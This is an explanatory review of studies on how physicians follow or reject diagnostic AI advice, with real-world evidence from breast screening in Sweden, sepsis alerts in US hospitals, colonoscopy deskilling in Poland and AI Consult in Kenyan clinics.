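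In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues asked whether doctors defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who have less training in reading them. Each participant got correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

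Whether the advice was labeled as coming from a program or a colleague made no significant difference to anyone's accuracy. Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, and another 28% diagnosed both correctly. Among the other physicians, 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% diagnosed both correctly. The study had no unaided group, so it can't show how many of these errors would have happened anyway. The comparison between labels doesn't depend on such a group, and it suggests that confident but wrong advice is about as dangerous from a colleague as from a program.

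The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but this scepticism did not stop them from following wrong advice. A hospital survey that finds doctors distrust the software is therefore a poor guide to whether they will follow its mistakes.

### When the patients' own outcomes contradict the software

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online. The disease and the drug were invented, so expertise could not help much. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients, one after another. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as hardly sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw at once whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, and the physicians could have discovered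 this from the outcomes.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not the software had labeled them "highly sensitive" to it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Each physician therefore treated about ten fewer patients in the second group. Because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points, about five fewer of those patients recovered. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the correct rating was 50 for both groups. Their average rating was about right for the patients without the label, at 51, but too high for the "highly sensitive" patients, at 69.5.

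In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the high group and 37% of the low group, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively.

The labels influenced what evidence the physicians collected. At these rates, a typical physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. In the other group, she treated 11 and saw about 8 recover. If she judged the drug by how many treated patients recovered, it seemed to work, and to work better in the "highly sensitive" group. To discover that it was useless, she had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, and the "highly sensitive" group had only six or seven untreated patients. Physicians who gave more doses also tended to rate the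 drug higher, which is consistent with this account but does not prove it. The selective labels problem in bail data is similar.

An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern in ordinary internet users. The experiments leave open whether doctors learn from outcomes in real practice, because the physicians knew only each patient's label and were not told whether the system had passed any tests. A doctor who assumes that a tool is based on thousands of earlier patients has some reason to trust it over what she saw in her own 60. In the second experiment, giving the useless drug also had no downside, so the physicians' clear mistake was believing that it worked. Their general attitudes to AI, measured only in the first experiment, did not predict how often they gave the drug.

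### Which errors do doctors catch?

Doctors probably resist wrong advice better if they form a view before seeing it. The physicians who withstood wrong advice in Xu's study had given their own diagnosis first. When the advice came first, the share of deferential physicians rose by 19 percentage points among those who got plain-language explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account published after the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, presents this as the weak point in doctors' resistance. The evidence is thin, because the study divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, about 19 in each, so the rise amounts to about four people. Overall, order made no significant difference to the physicians' final accuracy.

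Ordinary practice gives the idea some support. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the researchers' account of the chest X-ray experiment, notes that doctors often review a case themselves before asking colleagues for advice and discussing it. Software that displays its answer along with the image removes that first step. But the physicians in Qazi's study were free to think first and consult ChatGPT later, and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

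Some errors are also harder for a doctor to detect than others. In Gaube's experiment, wrong advice was especially harmful on two X-rays where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Readers often overlook these places, so a physician had to know where to look to reject the advice. In the skin study, people did better than the AI on images with atypical symptoms or unexpected features. Sánchez hypothesizes that errors in open-ended diagnosis are hard to catch because checking an answer takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently, though no trial has tested this directly.

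The form of AI advice may matter as much as its content. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with scans. Those who got help saw GPT-4's real answers, including its mistakes. When GPT-4 gave a single, wrong diagnosis, the radiologists' diagnosis matched it in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was sound. When it also set out its reasoning step by step, the figure was 30%. When it listed five possible diagnoses and put a wrong one first, 63% to 80% of the radiologists' diagnoses matched that one.

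Doctors may assume that a list of five diagnoses covers every possibility and stop looking for a sixth. However, GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format: five of the 20 with the single answer, four with the reasoning and seven with the list. If the seven included cases that radiologists also tend to get wrong, more of their answers would have matched GPT-4's errors for that reason alone. Still, step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably more likely to follow errors, while plain-language explanations made lay people more likely to do so. This fits Xu's suggestion that an explanation helps people who know enough to find the flaw in it.

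### Written cases and real patients

None of the doctors in these experiments was treating a real patient, which could make the results look worse than they would be in practice. Doctors risk nothing by getting an invented case wrong, and they cannot examine the patient, order another test or wait a day to see what develops. Any of these steps might expose an error before it does harm.

Other features of the experiments could make the results look better than they would be in practice. Qazi's physicians received wrong advice in half of their cases and Dratsch's radiologists in 30% of theirs, so an attentive participant had good reason to be suspicious. A busy doctor has much less reason to suspect a program that is wrong once in fifty cases. People who know that researchers are testing them may also check more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift.

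*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study from patient care of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The clinicians' failure rate was well below those in the mammography experiment, but the software, the disease and the doctors all differed.

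The number of patients harmed also depends on how often the software errs, and in most of these experiments the researchers set that rate. If doctors accept a quarter of a program's errors, they will accept five errors per thousand patients when the program is wrong for 2% of patients, and fifty when it is wrong for 20%.

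## When do doctors reject correct advice, and does the pair beat either alone?

Doctors can harm patients by rejecting good advice as well as by following bad advice. If a program correctly flags a clot in a patient's lung and the radiologist dismisses the flag, the patient goes home untreated.

An early trial suggested that doctors were not using much of the good advice a language model could give them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. Graders who did not know where an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it,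 an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The gap between 76% and 92% does not measure under-reliance, because nobody knows how often the model gave the physicians the better answer. The physicians wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had refined the prompt for the model working alone. Goh and colleagues therefore suggested training doctors in prompting or building good prompts into the software. The 92% figure also comes from only three runs through the cases.

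### Two ways of working with the model

A later trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), reused the same cases and scoring but left doctors with little prompting to do. Its 70 American physicians pasted each case into a version of GPT-4 that had standing instructions for joint diagnosis. In the AI-first workflow, 27 physicians saw the model's five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. In the AI-second workflow, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary references, then pasted in their answers with the case and kept or revised them. Both groups could also see a synthesis that showed where doctor and model disagreed and criticised each diagnosis.

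Physicians averaged 85% in the AI-first workflow, 82% in the AI-second workflow and 75% without AI. The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers, because the trial had no separate control group. Some of that group's 6.8-point gain may therefore come from looking at a case again. The AI-first group's 9.9-point gain does not have this problem, because it compares physicians randomly assigned to different groups.

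The model alone averaged 87% in the main analysis, though the paper's abstract gives 90%. Neither workflow scored higher, and the difference between the model and the assisted physicians was not statistically significant. The comparison may slightly understate the model's performance, because the graders counted only the first three of its seven next steps and nobody had told it to rank them.

For the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-second physicians' scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the model's output. They already had full marks in 61 of the 146 cases, so their scores rose in about six in ten of the remaining 85. These score changes don't show how often a physician saw a better answer and kept her own.

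The AI-first group did 8.9 points better than the AI-second group on these decisions. Seeing the advice first may have made doctors more willing to accept it, which helps when the model is usually right. But the order also changed the advice. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48% of the time in the AI-second workflow, compared with 3% in the AI-first workflow. A doctor who takes such a list as confirmation may only be seeing her own opinion repeated.

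Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement over the earlier trial. But their physicians also had more experience with language models, and no comparison group used ordinary ChatGPT.

### Which correct answers do doctors turn down?

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions without help. For each question, they then saw the answer of a program that searches medical literature and cites its sources, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and could change their own answers.

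Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 answers and spoiled 23. When they were wrong and the program was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time, nearly twice the rate in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. Their willingness to switch depended heavily on the citations:

| | Physician first wrong, program right | Switched to the right answer | Physician first right, program wrong | Kept the right answer |
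|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed to support the program | 121 | 93 (77%) | 23 | 8 (35%) |
| No citation seemed to support it | 50 | 17 (34%) | 25 | 23 (92%) |

Doubting answers that came without support protected the physicians from nearly all the program's unsupported errors. But in the 75 disputes in the bottom row, they would have been right 50 times instead of 40 if they had always followed the program. Over all 736 decisions, the published counts imply that the program alone was right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more than the physicians who used it.

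The researchers did not assign the supporting citations at random, so physicians may have judged a citation more favorably when they already found the answer plausible. The questions also came from public test collections that may have been in the underlying model's training data, so a program's lead on such questions may be smaller with new patients.

### How much weight do radiologists give a prediction?

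Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured this weight directly in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and use a slider to mark how probable each abnormality was. The radiologists sometimes also saw the patient's clinical history, the probabilities from an AI program that had only the X-ray, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

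By that standard, the program was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them but did not become more accurate on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

To find out why, the researchers compared the same radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI. One group read each case again after at least two weeks, and another gave an estimate first without the prediction and then with it. As in the blood test example earlier, a perfect reasoner would multiply her own odds by the strength of whatever new evidence the AI adds. The radiologists behaved roughly as if they used this formula instead:

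log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

A perfect reasoner would give both weights a value of 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is independent evidence that should multiply those odds by nine. Her estimate should rise to odds of 9 to 4, or 69%. With the weights above, it rises only to about 34%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs, also found that people gave AI recommendations too little weight.

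Giving too little weight to good evidence should only shrink its benefit, so it can't explain why the radiologists became less accurate when the AI was uncertain, with predictions in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a second mistake, the double-counting described earlier, in which radiologists treat the prediction and their own reading as independent evidence even though both come from the same X-ray.

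This can push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist who has seen a shadow puts the chance at 60%, and the AI's prediction is 25%. Because 25% is well above the base rate, she treats it as further evidence of disease and raises her estimate. But the AI's prediction already takes the shadow into account, so it may be a reason to lower her estimate.

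The researchers estimate that the AI pointed radiologists the wrong way in 22.5% of readings, raising their average error by about 4 percentage points in those cases. In another 25%, radiologists moved the right way without overshooting, and their average error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining half, they moved the right way but could overshoot, and their average error rose by about 3 points. These effects almost cancel out, which explains how radiologists can respond to an accurate program and gain nothing on average.

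### Dividing the cases

If radiologists combine the evidence badly, a hospital might do better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for one finding, airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should read almost every case alone. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI should still handle the cases where its predictions are confident, because radiologists who saw those predictions were less accurate than the AI and no faster.

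The result depends on how these radiologists used this program. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI. The radiologists also varied around the average, and 48% of them did improve with the AI. Accuracy was judged against the opinion of five experts, so if the program had spotted something all five missed, it would have been marked wrong.

The AI's confidence must also be a reliable guide to its accuracy, which may not be true of language models. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), set in a primary care clinic, the model's confidence was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was right. A clinic that left high-confidence cases to such a model would have no assurance that those diagnoses were more likely to be correct.

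Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in a 2025 editorial that radiologists and AI should have separate roles. Rajpurkar described radiology as "stuck between distrust and dependence" (Radiological Society of North America, 2025).

### Radiologists who set the tool aside

In hospitals, doctors also reject advice because they have no time to check it. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months observing 40 radiologists at a large American hospital. Three departments used AI tools that marked suspicious spots or estimated a child's bone age without giving reasons. The radiologists formed their own opinion first, then looked at the AI's result, which usually differed from theirs.

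Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI results. When the tool marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring slices of the CT scan and compared older images. One radiologist with three unexpected marks rejected one and added the other two to his report. The breast radiologists, who read images from over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each, looked briefly at most unexpected marks and dismissed them. One said she would "blow so many things off". In the bone-age department, radiologists tended to either ignore the result or accept it without much thought.

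The difference may be partly due to the images, since a radiologist can check a mark against many views in a CT scan but only a few in a mammogram. The breast radiologists also found it harder to judge whether a spot was malignant than to find it, and the tool's marks gave them little help with that judgment.

Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term outcomes to compare with the decisions, so it is unclear whether patients suffered. Many of the dismissed marks may have been false alarms. In one case, a radiologist recalled a patient because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague later judged the area benign. But another radiologist explained that she could not cancel a biopsy just because the software had marked nothing. Missing a cancer can do serious harm, so she may be right to go ahead even when the software is probably correct.

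The fieldwork dates from 2019, and habits can change as doctors get used to a tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that flags clots in the lung. They rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half of them while others accepted almost all, so a patient's diagnosis could depend on who read her scan. The falling rejection rate doesn't by itself show that diagnoses improved.

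### Does a doctor's override now lower accuracy?

On difficult written cases, recent models do better than doctors. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 model on 76 real emergency department cases, using only the text of the records. At triage, it gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians. In tests of how to manage patients, it scored 89% and physicians 34%. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care* (2026) reports that o3, a later model, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of the 302 they worked on. Newer models have since replaced o1 and o3.

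In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors published an essay in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care*. It uses such findings to argue, controversially, that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who checks its work will make the results worse. They expect AI to be ready to do some medical tasks alone by 2030.

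An invented example shows how this could happen. A doctor reviews 100 diagnoses by a model that is right 80 times. She corrects 16 of its 20 errors and wrongly changes 5 of its correct answers, which leaves 91 right. The model then improves and gets 95 right. If she corrects errors and wrongly changes correct answers at the same rates as before, she fixes 4 of the 5 errors but introduces about 6 new ones. The pair gets 93 right, two fewer than the model alone. Her skill has not changed, but there are now fewer errors for her to correct and more correct answers that she might wrongly change.

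The essay's main evidence is a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics, people who were better than the AI improved further with its help, but when the AI was better, adding people worsened its results. The dermatology results fit this pattern. The trial by Everett and colleagues is less clear, because physicians using the model scored slightly, but not significantly, below the model alone. An average over many experiments also cannot show that every kind of checking does harm. A doctor who overrode the model only when she had strong contrary evidence might improve on the results of even a very good model.

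Doctors often have such evidence because they know things that are not in the record. The X-ray experiment supports this, since radiologists were more accurate when they had the clinical history, which the AI could not access. But the history did not make them better at using the AI's predictions, and a language model can read a written history too. The doctor's remaining advantage is knowing what nobody has written down, such as how ill a patient looks. Doctors can no longer count on being better at gathering information, either. In 159 simulated consultations, according to Medical Economics, physician judges rated a Google system's history-taking favourably 85% of the time, compared with 50% for the physicians.

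Unusual symptoms may be another reason to let doctors override AI. A few studies since 2024 have found doctors equal to or better than AI, including on cases with atypical features. Models can also do worse on unfamiliar material. In the tests by Chanda and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 92.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but only 77.1% of open-ended questions drawn from case reports published after its training. The change of format may explain some of that drop, and no doctors answered the open-ended questions. o3 also did very well on the complex cases, which were hardly routine, so a doctor's judgment is not automatically safer for an unusual patient.

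The strongest objection is that tests differ from practice. Written cases come with the relevant facts already collected, while a doctor in a clinic can order a test or see the patient again tomorrow. Overall accuracy also gives every error the same weight, so a doctor who overrides the model mainly to rule out dangerous diseases could lower accuracy and still prevent harm.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). The physician Vinay Prasad, by contrast, called the essay's central claim "absolutely possible". Two of the essay's authors have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI venture, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. The essay concedes that most of the evidence comes from simulations, and that liability,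 regulation and payment rules limit trials of AI working alone with real patients.

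## What has happened to patients where diagnostic AI is in use?

Researchers have closely studied four uses of diagnostic AI on real patients: breast screening in Sweden, sepsis alerts in the United States, colonoscopy in Poland and primary care in Kenya. In Sweden and Kenya, large randomized trials followed patients after the visit. The American studies measured the accuracy of the alerts but not patient survival, and the Polish study compared doctors' results before and after their clinics began using AI.

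### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this workflow or to ordinary double reading.

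The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next screening appointment. If one reader with AI missed more tumours than two readers without it, there should be more interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final figures, and Sánchez reports the trial's earlier results. The recall and false positive rates cover only the first 80,033 women.

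| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Share of known cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support in breast cancer screening, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by 12%, with a confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. This met the criterion the researchers had set in advance for accepting the new workflow, which was to rule out a rise of 20% or more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", but the fall in interval cancers could be due to chance.

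The rise in cancers found at screening is much more certain, at 29% (confidence interval 9% to 51%), but its benefit to the women is harder to judge. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other 1.2 were probably tumours that radiologists would otherwise have found at the next screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others may be overdiagnosed tumours, which would never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity doesn't show how much the women benefited, because detecting harmless tumours also raises sensitivity.

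In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel takes a more confident view. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the panel interprets as a sign of benefit. But tumours that would never have caused harm are also likely to be small and slow to spread. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue, and this is better evidence for the panel's view. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

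The trial also compared two complete workflows, so it can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the help with detection. Radiologists may still have missed cancers because the software hadn't marked them, as readers did in the English eye-tracking experiment. If so, the workflow's other benefits outweighed the harm from those misses.

A software update could reduce the number of cancers that only one radiologist reads. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the MASAI rules, the share of these cancers read by only one radiologist would fall from about one in eight to one in fifteen. The update made no difference for interval cancers, as each version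 gave the top score to only about 45% of them.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that calculates a sepsis score from a patient's record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan independently checked the model on over 38,000 hospital stays. Patient Safety Solutions reports that the model raised an alert for 18% of patients, that only 12% of those flagged had sepsis, and that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis. At those rates, staff treating 1,000 patients would get alerts for about 22 with sepsis and 158 without it, and no alert for another 44 with sepsis. The model flagged only 7% of the patients whose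 sepsis clinicians had missed, according to MedCity News (2021).

One reason may be that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the score partly reflected that suspicion. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites a later analysis in which the model's reported success at identifying high-risk patients was 87%. This fell to 63% using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% using only data from before they ordered a blood culture. Epic had reported better results, but it used billing codes to determine who had sepsis and when. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that this definition was imprecise and of little clinical use.

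Mirugwe reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. If most of those alerts were false, as in Michigan, ignoring them saved time, but a patient with a correct alert might have waited for care.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a more flexible method and is trained using a clinical definition of sepsis, and each health system can adjust it to its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits at four health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old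 one.

Staff still face many false alarms and would have to check or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that will begin within 12 hours. The new version also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the definition before the model could score them. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means that only about 42% of all sepsis patients there get a timely alert.

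Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient is more likely to be counted as a correct prediction. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated doesn't count as a miss. Sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals switched to the new version, which suggests this effect was small, but they had already been using the old version's alerts.

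Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 on 198,494 visits without showing staff the scores, so that alerts could not influence the results. The area under the curve was 0.89. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, the model also flagged 19% of patients without sepsis, and about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected, the area under the curve fell to 0.75, so even the new version is less useful before a doctor has become concerned.

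None of these studies shows whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version. Mirugwe contrasts Epic's model with TREWS, a system Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. He cites a study at several hospitals that found lower sepsis mortality with TREWS. The two systems differ in their data, their definitions and the support hospitals gave them, so the involvement of clinicians may not explain the lower mortality.

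### Colonoscopy in Poland

AI may also affect patients whom doctors examine without it, if relying on it has weakened the doctors' own skills, an effect called deskilling. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect among doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The software marks possible growths on the screen, and across 20 randomized trials it raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma by about 8 percentage points.

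Four Polish centres installed the software at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before installation and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before installation and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

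The mix of patients had changed too. In the second period 45% were men, up from 38%, and men are more likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues argue that this makes the drop more striking. But the median age had also fallen, from 62 to 59, and age mattered more than sex. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones. The drop remained after a statistical adjustment for age and sex, but the adjustment only split patients into two age groups, at 60. For more than a third of the patients, the reason for the examination was unknown.

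The doctors' workload is a bigger problem for the causal claim. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take other patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors who worked faster would have found fewer adenomas, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The total workload may have risen less than this, because screening examinations had stopped. Even so, patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas.

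Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Deskilling can explain this only if the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for. A change in the patients or the pace of work would lower detection rates with and without AI, even if the doctors had lost no skill. The difference could also be due to chance.

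Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' abilities were unlikely to change much over the study period, which is also a reason to doubt deskilling in the strict sense. They also suggest that the doctors became less focused and motivated when they worked without AI, which could happen quickly.

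It is unclear whether any patient was worse off. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) per examination in both periods, though the numbers were small. If AI does weaken doctors' unaided work, the randomized trials have overestimated its benefit, because their comparison groups included doctors who used AI on other days. Tracking similar centres over the same months, but without AI, would help separate deskilling from the effects of the suspended programme.

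### Advice during consultations in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the notes to the language model GPT-4o whenever an officer finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medication. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red warning before going on, but can leave the decision unchanged.

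*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

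These reductions may partly reflect better notes, since the physicians never saw the patients and the tool prompts officers to write more complete records. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

At first, officers often ignored the warnings. The tool also ran invisibly for the comparison group, so the researchers could count the warnings those officers would have seen. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda then coached its officers and told each of them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red also fell, from 45% to 35%. The officers may have gained skill rather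 than lost it, or they may have learned what to include in their notes to avoid a red warning.

A later randomized trial tested whether patients recovered better when clinicians used AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, enrolled patients from April to July 2025 and followed them for 14 days. Treatment failures included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital transfers and harmful errors such as missed diagnoses. They occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

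After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate reversed to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. The uncertainty range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate.

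Part of the explanation may be that officers relied too little on the tool. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 19.5% of the warnings fully and 57.3% partly, and disregarded 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' response was justified in only 28% of cases. Penda's earlier study used coaching to get officers to act on warnings, but the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

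The trial's outcome measure could also miss real benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a defect. She credits AI Consult and says that on any other day "that child would have just gone home". A child with an undetected defect might seem well for two weeks and count as a treatment success in the trial.

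### How much harm do reports capture?

Among the trial's participants in Kenya, 27 went to hospital and six died, and the reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The trial was too small to rule out rare harm. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

Product recalls offer a broader but indirect record. By November 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 950 AI-enabled medical devices, and 60 of them had been recalled a total of 182 times, according to Mirugwe. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation. A recall shows that a product had a fault, but not how many patients the fault injured. Recall counts also exclude cases in which a doctor dismisses a program's correct advice.

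People also can't report a harm unless they connect the injury with the software. When a sepsis model raises no alert, the patient's record looks like that of any other patient whose diagnosis came late. Epic's first model had been on the market for about three years when the Michigan researchers published their check, and Sánchez notes that routine use had not exposed the weakness. False positives are also easy to overlook. Mirugwe cites an eye-screening program whose specificity was as low as 14% in public clinics in northern India, so it flagged up to 86% of the people without the disease. A needless referral takes up a patient's time and causes worry, but few people would report it as an injury.

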